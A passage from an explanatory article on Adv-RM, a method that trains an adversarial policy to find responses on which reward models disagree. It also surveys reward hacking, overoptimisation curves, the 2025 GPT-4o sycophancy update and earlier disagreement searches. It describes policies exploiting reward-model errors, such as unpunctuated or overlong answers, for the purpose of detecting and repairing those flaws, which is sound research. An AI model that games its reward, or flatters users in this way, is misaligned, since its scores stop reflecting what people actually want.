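# Training an adversarial policy to find responses on which reward models disagree

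## What is a reward model, and how does it go wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good a person would find the response. Developers use reward models in place of human judges when they train chatbots, but the models sometimes give high scores to bad responses. To find such errors, researchers can train a separate language model, the adversarial policy, to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, called Adv-RM, to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The adversarial policy learned to write answers without punctuation, and Nemotron gave them high scores.

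### How a reward model gets its scores

Writing an ideal answer to a question takes a person a long time, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, collected pairs by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

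To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects numbers to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

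P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a score gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%. During training, the loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if they chose the other, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

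The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 is meaningless without something to compare it with. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The problem persists in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model that uses a reward model of this kind. According to its description, the scores have no shared zero across datasets and a higher score does not always correspond to a better response.

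Reward models predict human preferences fairly well on ordinary responses. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Problems start when developers optimise responses for the reward model's score.

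### Training a policy against the score

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the starting policy is a language model that developers have already trained to follow instructions by showing it good answers. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

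Developers seldom maximise the score of a reward model alone. The standard objective is the average, over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes, of

R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. If the trained policy writes some response 20 times as often as the starting policy, the penalty for that response is about 3β, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

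*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training derives the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective. Each response's probability under the starting policy is multiplied by e^(R/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A large β therefore leaves the starting policy almost unchanged, while a small β moves nearly all the probability onto the highest-scoring responses.

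Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents leave out the penalty. He says this is partly because a program can often check answers in mathematics or code, and such verifiable rewards are much less prone to exploitation than reward models. But programs cannot check helpfulness, tone or style, so developers still need human preferences, or a model of them, for those qualities.

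### Why optimisation finds the errors

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving the response, or while making it worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The team also measured a bias towards length. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave the improved version the higher score only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

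A reward model with small errors on average can still do considerable damage, as Liu and colleagues explain. Each score can be treated as the true worth of the response plus an error. Over the responses in the preference data, the errors may be modest and may roughly cancel. But training moves the policy towards the responses with the highest scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. Harder optimisation selects more strongly for such errors.

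*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A starting policy has three possible responses to a prompt. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature lifts its reward above the other two. The reward would look informative if checked on the starting policy's output, because the better of the two common responses gets the higher reward and the bad response rarely appears. Under the e^(R/β) rule, the bad response starts out 24.5 times less likely than the best one and becomes more likely than it once its lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 24.5, or about 3.2. When β is very small, the policy produces the bad response almost every time, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to about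 0.4.

In that example, the bad response was rare but possible from the start. Training also leads a policy to write responses that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the reward model was trained on. People compared responses written by earlier models, so the reward model's score for anything very different is an extrapolation. Missing punctuation is probably an example. If nearly every answer in the preference data has commas and full stops, the reward model never learns how much to lower the score when they are missing. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs gives little warning of this problem, since those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

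In April 2025 a version of this problem reached ChatGPT users when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

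### Putting scores on one scale

Searching for responses on which two reward models disagree requires comparing their scores, but raw scores are not directly comparable because the models can differ in where their zero lies and in how widely their scores spread. Bukharin and colleagues therefore normalise each model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 by subtracting the model's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

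The same arithmetic gives the z-score of a single response, which is how many standard deviations its score is from the average. Suppose one reward model's scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another's average −10 with a standard deviation of 5. A 7 from the first and a 0 from the second both have a z-score of 2. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of responses have a z-score above 1.96 and another 2.5% have one below −1.96. Bukharin and colleagues use 1.96 as their line between usual and unusual. A z-score depends on which group of responses is used to calculate the average. In the Adv-RM experiments this group is usually a sample from the starting policy, so a high z-score means that the response stands out from what an ordinary instruction-tuned model writes.

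An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. Developers can train its members on different portions of the preference data, or on the same data in different random orders. They usually use an ensemble to reduce the effect of errors peculiar to one member, by training a policy on the average of the members' scores, or on that average minus a multiple of the scores' spread. Adv-RM instead uses an ensemble adversarially, searching for the responses its members score most differently, because a large difference tends to indicate an error.

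### Counting errors with a gold reward

Measuring reward hacking requires knowing how good the responses really are, and human labels cost too much for experiments that need hundreds of thousands of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats the scores of one large reward model as the truth, a method most later work has adopted. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as the preferred one. The team then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies. They could use the gold model to get the true score at any point. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold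 model much larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its top scorer, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the curve is d(α − β log d), which also peaks and then declines. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. In these runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though the team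 cautioned that this could depend on their training settings.

Independent random noise in the proxy's score would not explain why the gold score falls instead of just leveling off. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus such noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gain is smaller but the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore expected that most of the decline came from out-of-distribution failures. They use length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy eventually writes answers far longer than anyone wants. A search can find systematic mistakes like this, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a reward model.

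*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same curve with a proxy reward that comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and asked how much more preference data would help. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Their experiments, which picked or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, closely fitted the log M part. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000,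 the range they tested, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%, so collecting more ordinary comparisons is an expensive way to improve robustness.

Bukharin and colleagues use the gold set-up for half of their experiments. They relabel an existing preference dataset with a gold model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and train 8-billion-parameter proxy models on the new labels. In the other half, they attack reward models that developers had already released. These experiments have no gold model, so human annotators or large language models decide which responses are bad.

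Gao and colleagues acknowledged two limitations of using a gold model in place of human labellers. Labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted, and the gold model does not expose this. They also warned that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to human judges. If a proxy and its gold model both overrate the same bad response, the experiment does not detect the error.

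## Why should disagreement between two reward models point to an error?

Suppose one reward model, R1, ranks response A above response B, and another, R2, ranks B above A. If one response is better, one of the models has the order wrong. This holds whichever response is better, so a program can search for such conflicts before anyone judges the responses.

If the two responses are equally good, both models are wrong to rank one above the other, but neither response is bad. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that giving different scores to equally good responses is a serious weakness of current reward models. They separate good responses from bad ones well, but a policy can learn to exploit the score differences between responses of equal quality. A ranking conflict therefore proves that at least one model has made a scoring error, but the error may be harmless.

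### Why one response is not enough

Two reward models can contradict each other only in how they compare two responses. If R1 scores a response 2 and R2 scores it −1, they have not contradicted each other, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between a model's scores. The scores of an ensemble's members can therefore become offset from one another, and *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that their spread can then overstate the models' uncertainty.

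Normalising each model's scores to mean 0 removes a constant that applies to every response. It does not remove an offset that varies with the prompt. Preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt, so a model could add 1 to every answer about cooking and subtract 1 from every answer about law without changing its loss. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that model j gives to response y as

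R_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of the response, b_j is the model's offset for the prompt x, and e_j is an error that depends on the response. The offsets add to the disagreement between models, but they cannot change how a model ranks two responses to the same prompt, because they cancel when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. The models conflict when R1(A) − R1(B) and R2(A) − R2(B) have opposite signs.

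Two reward models can give very different scores and still rank responses the same way. If R1 scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and R2 scores them at −1 and −2, the models differ by 3 points on each response but both prefer A. If R1 instead gives 1.0 and 0.8, and R2 gives 0.8 and 1.0, they differ by only 0.2 points on each response but disagree about which is better.

Bukharin and colleagues measure disagreement on a single response by the standard deviation of the ensemble's normalised scores:

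U(x, y) = STD(R1(x, y), …, RK(x, y))

With two models, each score differs from their average by |R1 − R2|/2, so U is proportional to |R1 − R2|. U doesn't depend on which model gave the higher score, and it doesn't compare the response with another one. Adv-RM adds this comparison by using the starting policy's ordinary responses to the same prompt as a reference. If R1 scores a new response above the ordinary ones and R2 scores it below them, the two models rank the new response and the ordinary ones in opposite orders.

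Plain disagreement can also be large on a good response. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to a correct answer to "who created Superman?" Banerjee and colleagues attribute such variation partly to the randomness of training and to the small size of preference datasets, which typically hold a few hundred thousand pairs.

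### Which of the two models is wrong?

A ranking conflict does not show which model is wrong, so trusting R2 over R1 requires a further argument. R1 may have overrated a bad response, or R2 may have underrated a good one. A search for responses that R1 scores high and R2 scores low will tend to find both kinds of mistake, since either one widens the gap between the scores.

Gleave and Irving (2022) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that many settings of a network's parameters fit a finite training set about equally well but may give different predictions on new inputs. Two reward models trained on the same pairs should therefore agree where the data constrain them and diverge elsewhere, so a large disagreement suggests that a response is out of distribution. Bukharin and colleagues add that such a response is likely to be poor, because it departs from the competent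 responses in the preference data. There are many more ways to spoil a competent answer than to improve it. If an unusual response gets one high score and one low score, the low score is therefore more likely to be correct.

Each step in this argument only tends to hold, and an original and excellent answer could produce the same pair of scores. The argument also applies only to errors that the models do not share, because a response that both overrate causes no disagreement.

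*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models' answers. It measures how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model, and treats an improbable answer as a likely error. A system can then send only the doubtful questions to a stronger model, without needing answers labelled as right or wrong.

### Earlier searches for disagreement

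Researchers were generating examples to expose differences between two models before language models had reward models. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, did this to compare two formulas for image quality. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the pixels of a distorted image and those of the original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. A public test set contained 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, far too few to cover the space of possible images, so Wang and Simoncelli used a computer to construct the images that would best distinguish the two formulas.

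Their program added random noise to a photograph and then altered the noisy image in small steps. At each step it found the direction that would change SSIM fastest, removed the part that would also change MSE, and moved the image along what was left. One run raised SSIM as far as possible and another lowered it as far as possible, which produced two images with the same MSE and very different SSIM. If people could easily see that one was better, MSE had failed. The program then did the reverse, holding SSIM fixed while it raised and lowered MSE.

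In their main example, both formulas failed. One of the two images with equal MSE looked very good, while the other had lost many important structures. The two images with equal SSIM also differed in quality, because one had glaring distortions in a few places. Five viewers then judged 200 such pairs. At medium and high levels of distortion, they found the equal-MSE pairs much easier to tell apart, so SSIM was the better formula.

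Wang and Simoncelli noted that the method can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right. They added that the constructed images may be highly unnatural, and that one could then restrict the model to natural images. This restriction is less useful for reward models, because a policy in training will move towards unnatural text if the reward model scores that text highly.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, pushed two models in opposite directions on a single image. They compared neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Starting from random noise, their program adjusted an image until one network detected a 7 and no 3, while the other detected a 3 and no 7. It did this by maximising the smallest of four numbers:

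min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability network A gives to the presence of a 7, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The minimum is high only if all four conditions hold, and Golan and colleagues required at least 0.75. One image is enough to show a contradiction because the two networks' answers are incompatible. Reward scores have no such fixed meaning, so Adv-RM needs a reference response.

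Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 of these images, each made using two of nine networks, along with 100 ordinary digits. When both networks were standard classifiers, the images usually looked like no digit at all, so both networks were wrong. A network that had learned what images of each digit look like predicted people's judgements best overall. On the ordinary digits alone, the standard classifiers predicted those judgements better.

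The search requires no correct labels. People judge each image once, at the end, which makes careful human judgements practical. Conventional attacks on image classifiers usually rely on the assumption that a small change to an image leaves its true label intact, and Golan and colleagues avoid that assumption. They acknowledge that two networks can make the same error, in which case the search finds no conflict.

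Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had earlier proposed an adversarial search for errors in reward functions. They observed that a reward function usually stays fixed while a capable agent looks for ways to exploit it, and suggested making the reward function an agent too. It would look for situations that the system rated highly but a person would rate low, and would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checked. They also suggested combining several reward functions, for instance by taking their average or minimum, but warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of them.

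Amodei and colleagues proposed the adversarial reward function but did not build it. Bukharin and colleagues cite the proposal as a forerunner of Adv-RM, but object that its reliance on human annotators would be expensive and difficult.

### ReQueST

ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") came closer to putting the proposal into practice. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed it to train reward models for agents that act in an environment, such as a car on a track. It generates short sequences of behaviour, called trajectories, for a user to label, so the user can judge dangerous behaviour without the agent carrying it out.

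ReQueST needs a generative model of the environment, which it can learn from recorded behaviour. This model gives each trajectory τ a probability p(τ). The reward model is an ensemble of four small neural networks that classify each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, and each class carries a fixed reward. To produce a question for the user, the program searches for the trajectory that maximises

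J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The user labels every step of that trajectory, the networks train on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats. J is one of four objectives, and the program normally produces a separate trajectory for each.

| Objective J | Behaviour it finds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum disagreement | Behaviour that the four networks classify most differently | Collect labels likely to change the reward model |
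| Maximum predicted reward | Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Expose reward hacking |
| Minimum predicted reward | Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe states, which ordinary data may lack |
| Maximum novelty | Behaviour far from anything the user has labelled | Widen coverage while estimates of uncertainty are still poor |

ReQueST measures disagreement by taking the KL divergence between each network's class probabilities and the ensemble's average probabilities, then averaging it over the networks and the steps of the trajectory. The result is zero if all four networks give the same probabilities. This measure avoids the offsets that complicate preference scores, because the classes "good", "neutral" and "unsafe" have the same meaning for every network.

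The term λ log p(τ) keeps the invented behaviour realistic. The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so a high λ rules out trajectories that would hardly ever occur. If λ is zero, the search may return scenes that a user cannot interpret, but a very high λ may keep it from finding anything new. The best λ depended on the task. A car-racing game worked best with trajectories that strictly followed the generative model, while digit recognition worked best with an intermediate λ. A navigation task needed λ = 0, as Reddy and colleagues had designed it to.

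In that task, an agent had to reach a goal on a two-dimensional map without entering a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right, near the trap. Two baselines used labels only on the agent's behaviour during training. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other it acted at random. Neither baseline learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

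The navigation task also shows how maximising predicted reward can expose an error. The initial demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting even higher reward further in that direction. ReQueST's first reward-maximising queries were therefore in the upper right corner, well past the goal. After the user labelled them neutral, later queries moved into the goal.

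ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines on all three tasks. Much of the advantage came from asking about situations outside the training environment. When Reddy and colleagues sampled randomly from the generative model, without any of the four objectives, the reward models for digits and navigation still learned, but more slowly. Random sampling did clearly worse in car racing. When the digit and navigation tests used the same conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

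The benefit of seeking disagreement also varied by task. Removing it as an objective hurt performance on digits and navigation, while in car racing, removing the minimum predicted reward objective hurt most. Simulated users with access to the true reward provided all the labels, so the results do not show how well people would judge invented behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues remarked that objectives could be added together. Adv-RM in effect combines maximum disagreement with maximum predicted reward by looking for responses that the target scores highly and on which two reward models differ greatly. Both requirements are useful because a search for high scores alone may return responses that deserve them, while responses found only by disagreement may already get low scores from the target.

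Adv-RM also does not use the user's label. It treats a low score from the second model, R2, as the sign that a response is bad, and favours such responses by maximising a weighted gap, R1 − λR2, instead of plain disagreement (this λ is unrelated to ReQueST's). This removes the labelling that the 2016 proposal required, but it makes the method depend heavily on R2. Unlike a user's label, which can correct both models, R2's score is only another estimate from a model with similar training.

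### Does disagreement track quality in practice?

Gleave and Irving had tested a related premise on ordinary data. They trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. Each member started from the same language model but had a different random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the data. An algorithm then chose which 4,096 comparisons to reveal labels for. Choosing the ones on which the members disagreed most produced reward models no more accurate than choosing at random.

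To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from an "oracle" model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of each label. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error and found a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all started from the same language model. They also noted that their algorithm could choose only among existing summaries, and that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

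Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement is more informative on the new responses that Adv-RM writes. They trained two reward models on the gold model's preferences, using different random seeds, and measured the correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05 on responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. In a linear fit, disagreement therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in gold score among ordinary responses and 49% among adversarial ones (the squares of the correlations). The target reward model's scores were similar in the two sets, so they do not explain the difference.

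Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreements help find bad responses, while small ones contain little information about quality. They infer that subtracting disagreement from the reward during ordinary training, as some ensemble methods do, may mostly add noise.

Disagreement could still be related to error on ordinary responses, despite the correlation of −0.05. Bukharin and colleagues compared disagreement with quality, whereas Gleave and Irving compared it with error. If a reward model overrates some ordinary responses and underrates others, disagreement could indicate both kinds of mistake and still be uncorrelated with quality.

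The difference between the two correlations also depends on how much disagreement varies within each set. Height predicts weight fairly well in the whole population, but hardly at all among adults whose heights are within a centimetre of one another. Suppose the gold score falls by one point for every point of disagreement, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is −0.05 if the standard deviation of disagreement is 0.05 and about −0.7 if it is 1, even though the relation between disagreement and gold score is the same.

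The adversarial policy is trained to produce large gaps, so its responses should span a wider range of disagreement. Range alone would explain the published figures only if disagreement varied about 20 times as much among adversarial responses as among ordinary ones. If it varied less, the relation itself must be tighter among adversarial responses. A strong correlation can also arise when a set mixes normal and broken responses, even if disagreement does not help rank the responses within either group.

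Bukharin and colleagues also use the symbol U for two quantities, first the standard deviation of the scores and later the weighted gap, R1 − λR2. They report both correlations for U without saying which definition applies.

The near-zero correlation on ordinary responses fits plain disagreement better. When λ is large, the weighted gap depends mainly on R2, and R2 learned from the gold model's preferences, so a low R2 should usually go with a low gold score. For example, if each reward model's scores correlate at 0.6 with the gold score and at 0.9 with the other model's scores, a λ of 10 would give the weighted gap a correlation of about −0.59 with the gold score, far from −0.05.

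The choice of definition matters less for adversarial responses, where R1 is high and R2 is low, because the plain difference and the weighted gap both grow as R2 falls. Under either definition, the −0.70 is probably largely due to responses with low R2 scores also having low gold scores. It is therefore better evidence for using R2 in place of a human label than for using disagreement as a general measure of quality.

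## How is the search written as a constrained reinforcement-learning problem?

Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise for each response, but the search has two requirements: R1 must score the response highly, and R2 must score it low. Bukharin and colleagues start from a constrained problem, in which the policy maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit:

maximise the average of U(x, y), subject to R1(x, y) > T(x)

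The average is over prompts x and the responses y that the adversarial policy generates. U is the disagreement between the reward models, and the threshold T(x) is R1's average score for the starting policy's responses to x.

Each prompt has its own threshold, so the adversarial policy gains no advantage from prompts on which R1 scores every response highly. The threshold is low enough that about half of the starting policy's ordinary responses already pass, if their scores are spread evenly around their average.

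### Why plain disagreement is not enough

Bukharin and colleagues point out a flaw in this objective. Both models might score a response highly and differ only on how high. The invented scores below show this, with T(x) set to 0. The last column is the reward that Adv-RM finally uses, explained later, with λ = 10 and a penalty of 25.

| Response | R1 | R2 | Absolute difference | R1 − R2 | R1 − 10·R2 | Adv-RM reward |
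|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| C | −1 | −6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 59 | −26 |
| D | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −28.5 | −28.5 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −15 | −15 |

The search should find A, which R1 scores above the ordinary responses and R2 scores two standard deviations below average. Both models give B, D and E good scores and C a bad one, and C fails the threshold. Of the four responses that pass, E has the largest difference, so training a policy to maximise plain disagreement would favour E over A. The policy would learn to produce excellent answers to which both models give high scores that differ only in how high they are.

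### The weighted gap

Bukharin and colleagues therefore replace disagreement with a weighted gap and keep the same constraint:

maximise the average of R1(x, y) − λR2(x, y), subject to R1(x, y) > T(x)

Here λ is a fixed number, typically greater than 1. In their experiments they tried 8, 10 and 12.

Dropping the absolute value already removes some unwanted responses. D has a disagreement of 1.5, but R2 scored it higher than R1 did, so its gap is negative even when λ is 1. E remains a problem because its gap at λ = 1 is 3.0, larger than A's 2.8. Raising λ helps because R2 gives A a negative score and E a positive one, so A's gap grows and E's shrinks. A overtakes E once λ exceeds 1.05, and at λ = 10 their gaps are 20.8 and −15.

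A value just above 1 is enough for this pair but not for all. Suppose R1 scores another response 5 and R2 scores it −0.5, only slightly below average. That response stays ahead of A until λ passes 2.8. A large λ pushes the policy toward responses that R2 scores very low, which is what Bukharin and colleagues intended the weighted gap to do.

However, the gap then depends mainly on R2 and no longer measures disagreement. If both models score a response −3, they agree perfectly, yet its gap is 27, which is better than A's. C's gap is better still, at 59. Only the threshold excludes such responses, and when Bukharin's team removed it, the success rate of their attacks fell to zero.

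So the policy also gains little from raising R1's score far above the threshold. A response with scores of 0.1 and −2.1 would have a gap of 21.1 and beat A, although R1 scores it barely above average. In Adv-RM, a response therefore counts as "highly scored" if R1 scores it above the starting policy's average response.

None of these formulas contains the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF, which would discourage the unusual responses that the search is after.

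### The reward that the policy receives

To train the policy, Bukharin and colleagues turn the constrained problem into a reward with two branches:

If R1(x, y) > T(x), the reward is R1(x, y) − λR2(x, y).

Otherwise, the reward is R1(x, y) − P.

P is a constant penalty. (They call it C, but the table above uses C for a response.) They say it ensures that a response in the second branch always earns less than one in the first, but they list its value as −25. Subtracting −25 would add 25 points, so response C would earn 24, more than A. The value only makes sense as a penalty of 25, so that C earns −26.

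The second branch leaves out R2, and this omission matters more than the size of the penalty. If the reward for a failing response were the weighted gap minus 25, C would earn 34, still more than A. Because the branch omits R2, a response that the target already scores low gains nothing from a low R2 score, however low.

The second branch still includes R1's score, so the policy can learn from differences between failing responses. A failing response with an R1 score of −1 gets a reward of −26, and one with a score of −0.2 gets −25.2. If every failing response got exactly −25, the policy would learn nothing from a batch in which every response failed.

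The penalty is most useful early in training. Good answers tend to score well with both models, so most ordinary responses that pass the threshold have a negative weighted gap, as B and E do. Without a penalty, C would earn −1 and beat both. A policy that had not yet found a response like A could then learn to write answers just below the threshold, where R2's score no longer counts.

### When the guarantee fails

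Even with a penalty of 25, a failing response can earn more than a passing one. D passes the threshold, but its R2 score is 3, so it earns 1.5 − 30 = −28.5, which is less than C's −26. Bukharin and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. On any one prompt, a passing response always has a higher R1 score than a failing one, so it can earn less only if λR2 is greater than 25. This requires an R2 score above 2.5 when λ = 10, or above about 2.1 when λ = 12.

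Such scores are rare among ordinary responses. If R2's scores follow a bell curve, about 0.6% of them are above 2.5 and about 1.9% are above 2.1. High R2 scores should be more common among responses that pass R1's threshold, because the two models' scores tend to rise together. They should also cluster on particular prompts. T(x) adjusts for prompts on which R1 gives high scores, but the formula has no such adjustment for R2. If R2 scored most answers to some prompt well above 2.5, the reward would at first push the policy towards answers that R1 scores low.

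Putting C and D in the wrong order probably does little harm. Neither is the kind of response the search is meant to find, and A earns a far higher reward than both, so the error matters only until the policy finds something like A. A simple fix would be to set the penalty to at least λ times the highest score R2 has given.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out the size of a similar penalty for simulated robots that must not fall over. In their set-up, a robot that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step. They proved that safe actions are always worth more than unsafe ones if

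C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, and γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that reduces the value of later rewards. H is the longest possible delay between a fall becoming unavoidable and the fall itself. With no delay, H is 0 and the condition reduces to C > −r_min, so the unsafe reward must be lower than the worst ordinary one. The same rule applies to Adv-RM, where the worst ordinary reward depends on how high R2's scores go. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recalculates C during training from the rewards seen so far, while Adv-RM keeps its penalty fixed.

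Setting a very large penalty to be safe can also hinder learning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. The agent learned to enter the lava when the penalty was small, and took longer to learn a stable route when it was large. In Adv-RM, a very large penalty would make the difference between passing and failing so large that it would obscure the difference between A and B, which the policy most needs to learn.

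### An average constraint or one on every response?

Bukharin and colleagues write their constraint as an expectation of an inequality, E[R1(x, y) > T(x)]. Read literally, this is the share of responses whose R1 score exceeds the threshold, but the formula does not give a required share. It could also mean that R1's average score must exceed the average threshold. The two-branch reward resolves the ambiguity in practice by testing each response separately.

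If only the average R1 score were constrained, the search would prefer a policy that finds no errors. For example, a policy that writes B half the time and C the other half has an average R1 score of 0.25, above the threshold of 0, and an average weighted gap of 24.25, higher than A's 20.8. But neither response exposes an error, because both reward models rate B as good and C as bad.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the same problem "safety compensation". A language model trained to keep its average harmfulness below zero can meet that constraint with one response at −10 and another at 5, even though the second is unsafe. One of their experiments began with a model whose average was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the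 average constraint did not make it safer, but training that penalised each unsafe response did.

### A fixed penalty or an adaptive multiplier?

Researchers usually train a policy under a constraint by means of a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains the multiplier as a learned price for violating the constraint. If Adv-RM used one to constrain the average score, the policy's reward would be

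R1 − λR2 + μ(R1 − T(x))

The multiplier is μ, while λ is still a constant that the researchers choose. After each batch of responses, the training program would update μ by the rule

new μ = max(0, μ + η · average of (T(x) − R1))

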